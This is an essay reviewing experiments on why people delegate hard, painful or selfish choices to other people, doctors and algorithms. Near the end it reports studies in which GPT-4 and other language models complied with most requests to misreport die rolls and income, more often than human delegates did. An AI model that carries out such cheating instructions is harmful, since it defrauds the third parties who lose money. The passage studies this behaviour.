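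Participants were more willing to let the server choose when the flavours were close. On a scale from 1 (choose myself) to 7 (let the server choose), they averaged 3.76 when the flavours were close and 3.37 when they were far apart. They averaged 3.64 for unappealing flavours and 3.50 for appealing ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Closeness mattered mainly when both flavours were appealing (3.84 against 3.16) and made almost no difference when both were unappealing (3.69 against 3.58).

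Participants also answered eight questions about how they would feel if they chose a flavour and disliked it. Four measured regret, including how much they would want to kick themselves and how responsible they would feel. The other four measured disappointment, including how powerless they would feel to get a good flavour. People who expected more regret were more willing to delegate. Expected disappointment was not directly linked to willingness to delegate, but people who expected more of it also tended to expect more regret. This makes sense because a choice has to go badly before anyone can regret it.

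This supports the regret motive, but only weakly. Steffel and Williams estimated how much of the effect of close flavours passed through each feeling. The path through regret accounted for between 0.003 and 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, and the path through disappointment and then regret for between 0.001 and 0.03. The path from difficulty to delegation that involved neither feeling accounted for between 0.18 and 0.41. Most of the effect therefore comes from whatever else makes a hard choice unpleasant, and regret accounts for a small part. Participants answered the questions about regret after saying whether they wanted to delegate, so some may have adjusted their feelings to fit their answer.

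Bad options made people keener to delegate when they were choosing hotels for a boss, but made no reliable difference when they were choosing ice cream for themselves. This difference fits the motives of avoiding blame and regret. Someone choosing for herself knows that the flavour she rejected was just as unappealing, so she has little to regret. A boss who stays in a bad hotel may not know that the alternatives were just as bad, and may blame the person who booked it.

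### Walking away empty-handed

In another version of the ice cream experiment, 590 participants could choose between two flavours, let the server choose or go without. Few went without, 9% when both flavours were unappealing and 1% when both were appealing. Making the choice harder led more people to delegate but did not affect how many went without. People seem to opt out when they don't want any of the options, and to delegate when they want one but can't decide which.

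A shop should lose fewer customers if it lets them delegate the choice. Steffel and Williams asked students to imagine visiting a tea shop with either 6 or 30 teas. Without a salesperson, 64% would buy a tea from the small selection and 37% from the large one. When a salesperson could choose for them, 61% would buy from the small selection and 86% from the large one. Only 76 students saw the large selection and their purchases were hypothetical, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect is too large to be explained by chance.

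### Delegating selfish choices and lies

Besides gaining relief, people can use a delegate to get something they would be ashamed to take themselves. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which players called principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

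Kandul and Kirchkamp (2016), in *Do I care if others lie?*, point out that the agents in that study had no direct incentive to favour their principals, yet served the principals' interests better than the principals themselves had. Without agents, a substantial share of principals had divided the money fairly, but a principal who hires an agent does not have to make the decision to give a stranger nothing.

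Delegation did not hurt receivers in this way in the Zurich game, probably because dictators there were assigned delegates at random. Principals who hire agents repeatedly can learn which ones share least and keep hiring them. The hospital manager can do the same if she already knows which consultant tends to recommend closing small clinics.

Kandul and Kirchkamp studied lying instead of sharing. In their game, two senders knew which of five boxes held a prize of €8 for each of them and which held €4 for a third player, the receiver. The receiver didn't know where the prizes were and chose a box after reading a message about which one held his. Sometimes all the prizes were in the same box, so the senders had no reason to lie. At other times the senders could expect to win only by naming the wrong box. Each sender wrote a message and decided whether to send it or let the other sender's message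 go instead. Both senders had the same information, so expertise was no reason to delegate.

In Kandul and Kirchkamp's experiment, 10% of senders delegated sending their message when they had no reason to lie, and 31% did when lying paid. Receivers could not punish anyone, so the senders were probably protecting their self-image. The experiment built on Erat (2013), in which about 30% of senders delegated even though receivers could not tell who had sent the message.

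When lying paid, senders who wrote a truthful message delegated more often (47%) than those who wrote a lie (27%), as Kandul and Kirchkamp had predicted. Only 21% of messages were truthful when lying paid, so an honest sender who delegated would probably win the €8 through the other sender's lie. But these delegators' truthful messages may be weak evidence of honesty. A delegator's own message counted only if the computer picked the other sender and that sender had also delegated, so writing the truth put little money at risk.

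Delegating doesn't seem to have freed people from guilt. After each round, senders who had won money could share some of it with a different receiver. Kandul and Kirchkamp expected people who had delegated to feel less guilty than those who had lied themselves, and so to share less. Instead, delegation was associated with larger gifts. Perhaps the delegators still felt guilty, or perhaps generous people are more reluctant to lie themselves.

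### Effort, expertise and indifference

People also delegate for reasons other than avoiding blame or regret, such as saving effort. This could explain why people who faced 25 jelly bean flavours or a page of medical jargon delegated more. To test this, Steffel and Williams varied how much the choice of a new doctor mattered. Some participants imagined that they could switch doctors freely, and others that the choice was binding for a year. People who delegate to save effort should do it more when the choice matters less. Among those with a hard choice, 48% delegated when they could switch and 41% when they could not, a difference small enough to be chance. The test was also weak, because participants rated the binding choice as only slightly more important (4.93 against 4.56 on a seven-point scale).

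The hotel experiments are better evidence against the effort explanation. People delegated less when their boss would not know who had made the choice, even though choosing took the same amount of work.

Expertise matters a great deal. In the film experiment, participants could let a friend pick one of two foreign films. They did so 68% of the time if she had seen the films and 42% if she had not, a slightly larger gap than the one between hard and easy choices. But a hard choice raised delegation by about as much when she had not seen the films (from 30% to 54%) as when she had (from 57% to 79%), so people weren't delegating hard choices only to get a better film. They may still have expected some help from a friend who had not seen the films, though. People in a pretest rated her relevant expertise at 3.75 out of 7, perhaps because friends know each other's taste.

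Indifference is the most serious alternative explanation for the results of experiments on people's own choices. Someone offered silver or grey earbuds may not care which she gets, so she loses nothing by letting the experimenter decide. Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) report evidence from several large online experiments that people are more willing to give up a choice when they are less set on what they would choose. People could therefore delegate simply because they value the options about equally, without any fear of regret.

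Steffel and Williams offer a partial answer. Participants rated the close choices as harder, whereas an indifferent person should find them easy. A person can also be undecided because she cares about both options, like the manager who can't choose between her clinics.

Indifference is a weaker explanation for delegation when people choose for others. A person who didn't care which hotel her boss got would have no reason to delegate more when he would know who had booked it.

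### Why people don't toss a coin instead

The 2016 experiments included tossing a coin and postponing the choice as alternatives to delegating. People were more likely to delegate when choosing for others than for themselves, but they did not turn to delay or coin tosses in the same way. Saving effort and indifference do not easily explain this pattern, because a coin toss takes less effort than delegation and should satisfy an indifferent person. Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham argue that delaying or tossing a coin leaves the chooser responsible, while delegating to a suitable person does not.

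This seems to conflict with the Zurich result, where rolling a die reduced the punishment dictators received. But receivers may have been lenient because the die was more likely than not to produce a fair split, whereas a coin toss between two bad hotels gives the boss a bad hotel either way. People who want to avoid blame also have good reason to prefer a human delegate, who protected dictators better than the die did. If the odds explain the leniency, people should be more willing to toss a coin when one of the options is good for the person affected. An experiment could test this.

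### Small stakes

In Steffel and Williams's experiments, only the choices about earphones and jelly beans were real; participants imagined the others. Imagined choices can show that people see delegation as a way to escape responsibility, but not how many would delegate if a real boss or a real injury were involved. The real choices followed the same pattern as the imagined ones, which makes the findings more credible, but their stakes were low.

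On scales from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), participants rated even the hard choices below the midpoint, at 3.69 for choosing a doctor and 3.38 for choosing between close ice cream flavours. Closing a clinic is much harder, so the results may not carry over. The manager would have more to regret and more blame to fear, but she might also feel she has no right to delegate such a serious choice.

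In his lying experiment, Erat varied how much the receiver lost if a sender deceived them. A larger loss did not make more senders tell the truth, but it did make more of them delegate. The harm to the receiver, however, was only money lost in a laboratory game.

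## Painful tradeoffs and the wish for an adviser who decides

A painful tradeoff is a choice in which every option means giving up something the chooser considers important and thinks she should not have to give up. The hospital manager's choice is painful as well as difficult, because some patients will be worse off whichever clinic she closes. A person who likes two ice creams equally may also find it difficult to choose, but won't suffer over it. A tradeoff can be painful even when the answer is clear, since the manager might work out that closing the north clinic does less harm and still hate doing it.

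### What makes a tradeoff painful

In *Decision Making as Coping* (2005), the consumer researcher Mary Frances Luce points out that any real choice means giving something up, so even a lucky traveller may feel some distress about choosing the beach over the mountains. She and her colleagues found that people feel worse when the options bear on goals they value highly, and when all the options look bad. Cancer patients often face both conditions. For example, they might have to choose between radiation, which lowers the immediate risk of death by 5%, and surgery, which adds two years to life expectancy.

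Luce thinks people cope with a painful tradeoff in two ways at once. They work harder on the decision because it matters, and they avoid weighing one valued thing against another because that hurts. For example, a patient can avoid the comparison by looking only at survival, or by picking an option for a reason unrelated to the tradeoff, such as her doctor's recommendation.

In one experiment, Luce asked people to imagine choosing one of four cars. Some compared the cars on features such as handling and sound quality, and others on features such as crash survival and pollution. People in a pretest had rated survival and handling as about equally important, but survival is tied to a more deeply held goal. Luce also told some participants that they had already tentatively chosen one of the cars but could switch at no cost.

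Without that label, 43% chose the car, whichever features they saw. With it, 55% chose the car when comparing handling and sound, an increase that could be due to chance, and 87% did when comparing survival and pollution. People who had to weigh crash survival against other things apparently used the label as a reason to stop weighing. Those who kept the labelled car had taken longer to decide, so they weren't being lazy. They also expected to feel less distress than others if they had to make the same choice in real life. Luce suggests that a doctor's recommendation gives the same relief, but this is an inference, because the participants were keeping a car rather than following an adviser.

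### Advisers who leave the choice to the advisee

Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020), in *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, ran six experiments with 3,867 people to test how people judge advisers who do or do not make a recommendation. In the first, 196 people recruited in Chicago's parks imagined choosing between two medical procedures and asking their doctor what to do. The doctor always reminded them that both procedures had risks and that either could turn out well. The doctor then told half the participants which procedure to choose and told the other half that the choice was theirs.

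Kassirer and colleagues call the first kind of advice paternalism and the second autonomy. Their typical paternalistic doctor admits that no choice is objectively correct, then adds "if I were you, I would choose Treatment A". This is only a recommendation, because the patient can still refuse and so makes the final decision.

Participants rated the doctor who recommended a procedure as more competent (5.08 against 4.68 on a scale from 1 to 7) and more helpful (4.58 against 4.04). They were also more willing to return to that doctor or recommend the practice (4.33 against 3.76). Each gap is about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The experimenters picked the recommended procedure at random, so the doctor got higher ratings just for recommending one.

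The second experiment added a financial adviser discussing two retirement plans and a senior colleague discussing how to approach an important presentation. Each cell in the table gives two average ratings, first for the adviser who left the choice to the advisee and then for the one who made a recommendation.

| Adviser | Helpful | Competent | Would return or recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.36 → 5.43 | 5.18 → 5.52 | 3.67 → 5.03 |
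| Financial adviser | 3.87 → 5.04 | 4.82 → 5.38 | 3.50 → 4.57 |
| Senior colleague | 4.54 → 5.35 | 5.78 → 5.76 | 4.45 → 5.18 |

People found the adviser who made a recommendation more helpful in all three cases, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation overall. The results for competence were weaker, and the colleague who left the choice open seemed just as competent as the one who recommended an option. Kassirer and colleagues had suggested that people who get no recommendation suspect the adviser of either not knowing the answer or withholding it. The ratings fit the second suspicion better, since helpfulness explained more of people's willingness to return than competence did.

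When people could compare both kinds of doctor side by side, 67.5% chose the one who recommended a procedure over the one who left the choice to the patient. This preference was weaker than the ratings might suggest. Whether the patient had asked for a recommendation made no reliable difference.

Advisers who make a recommendation might seem more helpful simply because they appear to be making more effort. To test this, Kassirer and colleagues had some advisers also discuss similar cases and what earlier patients or clients had chosen. This guidance halved the gap in helpfulness, from 0.76 points to 0.38. It mattered at least as much as the recommendation. Advisers who gave guidance but left the choice open scored 5.25 for helpfulness, slightly above the 5.07 for those who gave a recommendation without guidance. A doctor who doesn't want to steer a patient can therefore regain most of the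 lost goodwill by explaining more.

Doctors did not foresee these reactions. When Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 physicians which kind of advice patients would prefer, between 48% and 56%, depending on the question, expected them to favour the doctor who left them the choice. A small group of 38 financial advisers predicted their clients' reactions much better, with 82% to 97% expecting them to favour a recommendation. In a press release from her business school, Chicago Booth, Emma Levine says doctors seem "more worried about being blamed later" than other experts.

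### Easy choices and bad outcomes

The first five experiments used imagined cases that the experimenters had described as hard. In the sixth, 805 people chose between two real raffles, one that paid sooner and one that offered a larger top prize after two weeks. They started with 50 cents and could end up with as little as 38 cents or as much as $10.50. A supposed expert explained the raffles, then told half of the participants, "You should really choose whichever raffle you're more comfortable with," and recommended one of the raffles to the other half. Participants rated the expert and set the expert's pay, from 0 to 10 cents.

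On average, the expert who recommended a raffle earned no more than the one who didn't, and got no better ratings. Only people who found the choice hard favored the recommending expert, while people who knew what they wanted tended to prefer the one who left the choice to them. The regression implies that someone at the very top of the difficulty scale would pay the recommending expert about one cent more, and someone at the very bottom about one cent less. So the finding that people pay advisers less for leaving them the choice holds only for hard choices, and even then the difference is tiny.

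After the draw, participants could change their ratings and the pay. Kassirer and colleagues found no sign that a good or bad outcome changed how they judged either kind of advice. This finding may not apply to medical decisions, because the worst outcome cost a participant 12 cents and the expert had already admitted that nobody could tell which raffle was better. Someone who follows a doctor's recommendation and ends up disabled may be less forgiving.

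### Parents who chose and parents whose doctors chose

The surgeon Atul Gawande wanted doctors he had never met to decide on treatment for his premature daughter. He knew far more medicine than most parents, but he could not have lived with the guilt if he had chosen wrongly. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) opens with his case, then examines 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died in intensive care after a decision to limit life support. Nine interviews were with parents in the United States, who had made that decision themselves, and ten were with parents in France, where the doctors had made it.

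The American parents spoke often of guilt. One mother, whom the researchers call Sharon, said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." Another, Bridget, kept asking herself what would have happened if the ventilator had stayed on. None of the French parents mentioned guilt, even indirectly, and most seemed less distressed. One French mother, Nora, said she had never blamed herself.

But few of the parents simply wanted someone else to decide. Most of the Americans seemed satisfied to have taken part in treatment decisions, though they wished they hadn't had to make this one. Bridget, who blamed herself for the final decision, was also angry that doctors had done earlier procedures without asking her. In France, Denise preferred that the doctors decide but said they shouldn't be the only ones to say stop. Corinne was upset that nobody had involved her, but approved of the doctors' wish to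 spare mothers the choice.

The interviews can't show that choosing caused the guilt, because the hospitals differed in other ways. The American parents dealt with medical teams that changed more often, and the French doctors shared less information about alternatives. French parents also seemed to trust their doctors more. *Autonomy Gone Awry*, by Orfali and Gordon, describes the larger study the interviews come from. In that study, French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better with a death, but Orfali and Gordon could not separate the effect of who decided from the effect of how each hospital was run.

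Botti and colleagues gave American students an imagined case and varied only who made the decision. Julie, a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage, will die if the doctors turn off her ventilator. If they keep it on, she has a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with such severe damage that she will never walk or speak. Some students made the choice as her parents, and others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw treatment. Of the students who chose, 71% also withdrew treatment. The main comparison left out the rest so that Julie died in every case.

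The students who had chosen rated their negative feelings at 7.35 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.61 for those whose doctors had chosen after explaining both options. The choosers felt worse even though they were more confident that the decision was the best one (6.77 versus 5.59), so uncertainty about the right answer can't explain their distress. This is the clearest evidence that painful choices differ from difficult ones. Another group read that the doctors had decided without mentioning the option of continuing treatment, and felt as bad as the choosers (7.53). Having doctors decide spared people some distress only if the doctors also told them about the alternative.

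The students who chose strongly disliked having to do it, rating how much they liked it at 1.60 out of 9. But their wish that the doctors had decided instead averaged only 2.74. Students whose doctors had decided had a stronger wish to have made the choice themselves, averaging 4.76. The same pattern appeared in two more experiments, including one in which the doctors kept the ventilator on.

The evidence is less clear on how content people are to have a doctor decide. Students in the first experiment rated how much they liked not having to choose at 6.54, but a nearly identical version in the third experiment got 3.79. Botti and colleagues also believe that tragic choices weaken the wish to decide for oneself, but their experiments can't confirm this because they included no ordinary choice for comparison.

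### When people resent losing a choice

Other evidence suggests that many people want to make painful choices themselves. Medical Xpress (2009) reported a study in which the physician Douglas White and colleagues showed two videos to 169 people who were making decisions for critically ill patients. The videos showed the same conversation about limiting life support, but the doctor gave an opinion in only one. The version with the opinion was preferred by 56% of participants, and the version without it by 42%. J. Randall Curtis, president of the American Thoracic Society, said the result had changed how he practised, because he had assumed that almost all families wanted a recommendation.

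Johnson, Bautista and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Surrogates' Preferred Level of Control*, asked 230 surrogates how much say they wanted over life support. According to *Surrogate decision-makers want full authority* (2011), more than half wanted to make the final decision themselves rather than share it with doctors or hand it over. These surrogates had real patients, so their answers deserve more weight than those of students imagining a baby.

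The interviews in *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making* show that people with Parkinson's disease often left technical matters, such as the dose of a drug, to their doctor, but wanted more say over treatments that could seriously affect their quality of life. Those treatments probably involved the most painful tradeoffs, so this finding goes against the idea that people delegate most when a choice hurts most. Some patients also needed to trust a doctor before delegating anything.

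Much of the conflict disappears once we separate recommending from deciding. In Kassirer and colleagues' experiments, the people who rewarded advisers received a recommendation and made the final decision themselves. The French parents and the participants who imagined being Julie's parents had no say, and many of them wanted some. People seem to welcome a recommendation when they have no firm preference and the adviser knows more than they do. They are more likely to resent an adviser who decides for them, especially when the decision depends on their own values or the adviser hides the alternatives.

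Botti and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to testing this. In it, Julie's doctors gave the opinion that nothing could be done except withdraw treatment. Some students then had to make the choice, while others read that the doctors had made it. The two groups felt about equally bad (6.81 and 6.89), whereas without the doctors' opinion the choosers had felt clearly worse (7.42 against 6.40). The choosers were still much less keen than the others to change places. A firm recommendation seems to have removed the extra distress of choosing while leaving the choice with the students.

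Botti and colleagues say the doctors' opinion made choosers feel less like the cause of the death. But nearly half of the narrowing in the gap between the groups came from those who hadn't chosen, who felt worse when the doctors said nothing else could be done, perhaps because it took away their hope.

### Should advisers decide?

Some readers will conclude from these experiments that advisers should make painful choices for people. The argument needs four premises:

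1. People facing a painful tradeoff prefer an adviser who tells them what to do.
2. Getting what they prefer is good for them.
3. The adviser will choose at least as well as they would.
4. No right to make the choice themselves outweighs these benefits.

There is good evidence that many people prefer a doctor who gives a recommendation, but it doesn't show that they want the doctor to decide. Even so, a third of the people who compared two doctors chose the one who gave no recommendation, as did two-fifths of the surrogates in White's study. A rule that doctors should always decide would go against the wishes of a large minority, and probably of a majority in intensive care.

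It is less clear whether getting a recommendation is good for people. The American parents' guilt suggests that some people suffer a lot from having to choose. But Kassirer and colleagues mostly measured what people thought of the adviser right after the advice, which is closer to customer satisfaction than to welfare. They also warn that people who rely on recommendations may become worse at making decisions over time.

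An adviser often knows the facts better than the person seeking advice, but a painful tradeoff also depends on which loss that person would rather bear. An oncologist can estimate the risks of surgery without knowing whether a particular patient would accept them for two more years of life. But Luce's research suggests that patients may not consult their own values either, because they avoid weighing them. A doctor who asks what matters to the patient and then makes a recommendation may reach a better decision than either would alone.

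The objection from autonomy is that the choice belongs to the patient even if the doctor would choose better. Some ethicists also object to recommendations, because an unsure patient may just yield to the doctor. In one of Kassirer and colleagues' experiments, about 92% of the people who received a recommendation said they would follow it, and a recommendation that almost everyone follows is close to a decision. The same worry applies to a planning system that offers its approver one recommended plan instead of several unranked ones.

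One reply is that people can choose to depend on others. *Basic psychological needs satisfaction of stroke patients* calls this "autonomous dependence" and gives the example of an 80-year-old man who always listened to a doctor friend. He had decided whose judgment to trust, and it would be odd to protect his autonomy by refusing to advise him. Participants in Kassirer and colleagues' first experiment seem to have agreed, since they rated the recommending doctor as no less ethical than the other doctor (5.15 against 5.08).

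This reply works only if the person could have refused. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* argues that relying on medical expertise does not by itself unduly threaten a patient's autonomy. Problems arise when patients overestimate how good that expertise is, or when going against a doctor takes unusual self-confidence. The reply therefore defends a doctor who makes a recommendation the patient can easily turn down, but not one who decides without asking.

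Doctors who refuse to recommend anything may also have self-interested reasons. Botti and colleagues note that many Americans see patient autonomy as a way for doctors to protect themselves by shifting responsibility to patients and families. If a doctor fears a lawsuit and a parent fears guilt, each has a reason to want the other to choose. When a doctor says "it's your decision," the parent can't easily tell whether the doctor is respecting them or avoiding blame.

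Neither Luce nor Kassirer and colleagues conclude that advisers should decide. Luce writes that the distress decisions cause is not a general argument for taking control away from patients, who vary in how much control they want. Relias Media's *Should docs recommend to limit life support?* reports that White and colleagues advised doctors to ask surrogates whether they want a recommendation. Asking respects both the surrogates who want one and those who don't, but it doesn't completely spare anyone the distress of choosing. As Botti and colleagues point out, handing a choice to a doctor is itself a decision, and a parent who does so may feel guilty about handing it over instead.

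## Delegating to a machine

If the hospital manager lets the planning algorithm close a clinic without her approval, the algorithm becomes her delegate, as her deputy was, but nobody can punish it by dismissing it or cutting its pay. The patients might direct all their anger at her for trusting a machine with their care, or they might forgive her because she had even less control over the machine's mistake than over her deputy's.

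Whether the patients forgive her is a separate matter from why she used the algorithm. She may have used it only because it plans well, and not expected the patients to be lenient. Or she may have hoped to escape blame and been blamed anyway.

### Failing by machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people treat a delegator more gently when the delegate is an algorithm. At a German university, 149 participants each answered ten visual logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's bonus. The experimenters picked one of the ten answers at random, and the stranger received the bonus if it was right.

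About half the participants could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm. Feier and colleagues programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, and showed each participant a chart of how often the possible delegates failed. The puzzle answer did not affect the delegator's own pay, so delegators, unlike the dictators in Zurich, could not gain by being unfair.

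The strangers could raise or lower the delegator's pay by up to 40 points, with ten points worth €1. As in Zurich, they set an amount for every possible situation before learning which one applied. The table shows the average number of points they added.

| Possible delegate | Result for the stranger | Participant used own answers | Participant delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Extra money | 20.28 | 20.94 |
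| Another person | Nothing | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Algorithm | Extra money | 23.78 | 27.00 |
| Algorithm | Nothing | 8.53 | 12.96 |

After a failure, the strangers gave participants who had delegated to a person about one point more than those who had relied on themselves, a difference that could easily be chance. They gave those who had delegated to the algorithm 4.43 points more than the self-reliant participants, or about 44 cents, which is less likely to be chance (p = .041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, although the average participant received a small bonus even after a failure.

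The evidence for that comparison is weaker than it looks. The study compared delegators with non-delegators separately for each kind of delegate, but did not report a test comparing the algorithm with the human delegate. The advantage of delegating was 3.46 points larger with the algorithm. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the kind of delegate made no difference. Participants who used the algorithm also got 3.22 points more than non-delegators when it succeeded, although that difference could be chance too. The strangers may have slightly approved of using an algorithm, whatever the outcome, in which case the extra points after a failure have little to do with blame.

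Gogoll and Uhl, two of the same researchers, had earlier found something closer to the opposite. In their experiment, described in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), people could hand a decision in a trust game to a person or to an algorithm that copied human behaviour. Impartial observers rewarded delegation to a person more than delegation to the algorithm, whether the outcome was good or bad. These observers had nothing at stake, whereas Feier's strangers were judging their own losses, but it isn't obvious why having a stake should make people more lenient about delegation to machines.

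Another odd result is that delegating to a person brought no protection in Feier's experiment, though it had protected dictators well in Zurich. One likely reason is that a wrong answer to a puzzle is an honest mistake, so there was little blame to avoid. Another is that the strangers could change only the delegator's pay, whereas the receivers in Zurich, if angry, could take points from the delegate instead.

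For the same reason, the experiment can't show where any missing blame went. Feier and colleagues discuss a possible "retribution gap", the philosopher John Danaher's term for cases where a machine causes harm and people want to punish somebody but find no suitable target. Their anger may fade, or they may direct it at a bystander. After a self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, some residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash.

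### Following an AI's advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied people who received advice but made the final choice themselves. They had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Most first read a text recommending one option, written by another participant or by OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

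A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the decision-makers. Each judge had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The judges knew what the advice recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but did not read the text.

Judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who had kept everything without advice. They spent 4.35 points if a person had recommended keeping everything and 4.33 if an AI had. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or an AI. Judges punished people who kept everything after advice to share more than those without advice, spending 6.21 points when the advice came from a person and 6.03 when it came from an AI.

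This study is much better evidence than the puzzle experiment about the difference between human and machine advisers. The sample was large, every judge saw both kinds of adviser, and the data rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point after selfish advice. If people forgave those who followed a machine more than those who followed a human, the difference should have appeared here.

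The judges held selfish people slightly more responsible if they had followed an AI rather than a human, but did not punish them more. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), their ratings averaged 35.74 for those who had followed an AI and 37.79 for those who had followed a human.

Leib and colleagues offer several explanations, including that judges were unwilling to pay for the extra punishment. The wording of the rating may also matter, because judges had to divide responsibility between two parties but could punish only one. The simplest explanation is that two points out of 100 is too small a difference to affect how people use their money.

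The results of the two experiments may differ because Feier's participants delegated and Leib's took advice. Someone who follows advice still makes the selfish choice herself, so it may hardly matter who suggested it. Someone who delegates is at fault, if at all, for her choice of delegate, and observers may think she had less control over a machine's failure than over a person's. If this explanation is right, the manager who approves the algorithm's plan should expect about as much leniency as if she had followed a consultant, and only the manager who lets the algorithm decide might get more.

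That account is plausible but untested, because the experiments differ in other ways too. Feier's participants made mistakes, while Leib's took money that could have gone to charity. The gap between human and machine delegates in the puzzle experiment may also have been due to chance, in which case there is nothing to explain. Running the Zurich game with an AI as the second player, once with the AI deciding and once with it only recommending, would help settle the matter.

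### Sharing a decision with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel tested whether a machine also eases the chooser's own sense of responsibility in an experiment with 399 people in Jena, Germany. In the simplest version of their game, a dictator chose either €12 for himself and €2 for a receiver, or €10 for each. In another version, two dictators chose at the same time, and the receiver got the €2 only if both chose the unequal split. In the last version, a computer chose for the second dictator, who still received the money. The computer picked each option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and the participants knew this.

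Before learning the result, dictators rated how responsible they felt for the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who decided with another person felt 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Those who decided with the computer felt about as responsible as those with a human partner. Their ratings were about two points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Guilt ratings hardly differed between versions. Selfish choices were most common among dictators with a human partner and least common among those who decided alone, but these differences could also be chance, as each version had only about 60 deciding dictators.

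The finding needs some caution because *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), an earlier conference version of the work, reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility when it compared machine and human partners. Also, no one in this game gave up the choice, since each dictator could guarantee the equal split by choosing it. The hospital manager is in a similar position when a clinic closes only if both she and the algorithm favour closing it. If people feel less responsible even when they could have stopped the result alone, they might feel even less responsible after handing over the choice completely.

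### Vague instructions

People who delegate to a machine must tell it what to do, and some methods require more explicit instructions than others. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, grouped into four studies, on whether the method of instruction affects how much people cheat. In the first two studies, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported them. They earned from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

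Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. The program took its instructions in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Picked an honest, a partly inflated or an all-sixes set of past reports | About 50% |
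| A program with a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how much cheating damages a person's view of herself. To cheat with rules, she must write down that a 1 should become a 6. With the dial, she can choose profit and leave the false reporting to the program. They compare this to plausible deniability, and had predicted that the examples and the dial would produce more cheating than the rules. They had not expected the rules to produce more cheating than reporting in person. The rules were not vague, so having something else make the report seems to be enough to make people somewhat less honest.

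The dial may exaggerate the effect. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they set it all the way to accuracy. Random settings would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14%, which is very close to the actual figure. But participants did not set it at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that at least a third of those who cheated did so to the fullest extent, about twice as many as random settings would produce. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the reported rolls instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest, and when they relabelled the two ends of the dial.

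It's harder to say whether vagueness works as an excuse. The participants probably had a good idea of what the program would do, because when Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a program would report after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were right. The vaguer methods let participants cheat without putting it into words. A more innocent explanation is that participants took a dial marked "maximize profit", supplied by the experimenters, as permission to use it. Köbis and colleagues asked about guilt and responsibility at the end but found no clear pattern in the answers, so the idea that vagueness eased people's consciences rests on the order of the four percentages.

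Vague instructions may work less well as an excuse to other people than to oneself. In a later study, participants wrote instructions to a human or a language model in their own words. Going by the writers' stated intentions, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, but human raters who read them thought 40% did. Some raters probably misread honest instructions. A manager who tells the algorithm to "protect the hospital's finances" might persuade herself that she never chose to close the north clinic, but her patients may not believe it.

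Companies often give machines vague goals. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-hailing algorithm that urged drivers to move elsewhere to create a shortage and raise prices. They also mention rental-pricing software that its seller, RealPage, advertised as pursuing every opportunity to increase the price. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, even though its software's goal was vague.

### Machines that do as they are told

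A human delegate can refuse to cheat. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer had wanted. When the writer wanted as much cheating as possible, people complied fully 42% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4.

The pattern was similar in a second game, where participants reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. People complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. Three other models also mostly complied in both games. The most effective countermeasure was an explicit ban on the specific misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness were less effective. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current systems would comply.

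A delegate that seldom refuses is useful to a delegator who wants a selfish result. The principals in Hamman's study had to search for agents who would share little with the recipient. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants could choose a delegate based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

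### Whether people use machines to escape blame

Feier's participants delegated 56% of the time when the delegate was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference that could be due to chance. More delegation to the algorithm would be expected if people delegated to machines to escape blame. The best predictor of delegation was how many puzzles participants thought they had got wrong. People who doubted their own answers delegated, which was sensible for the stranger.

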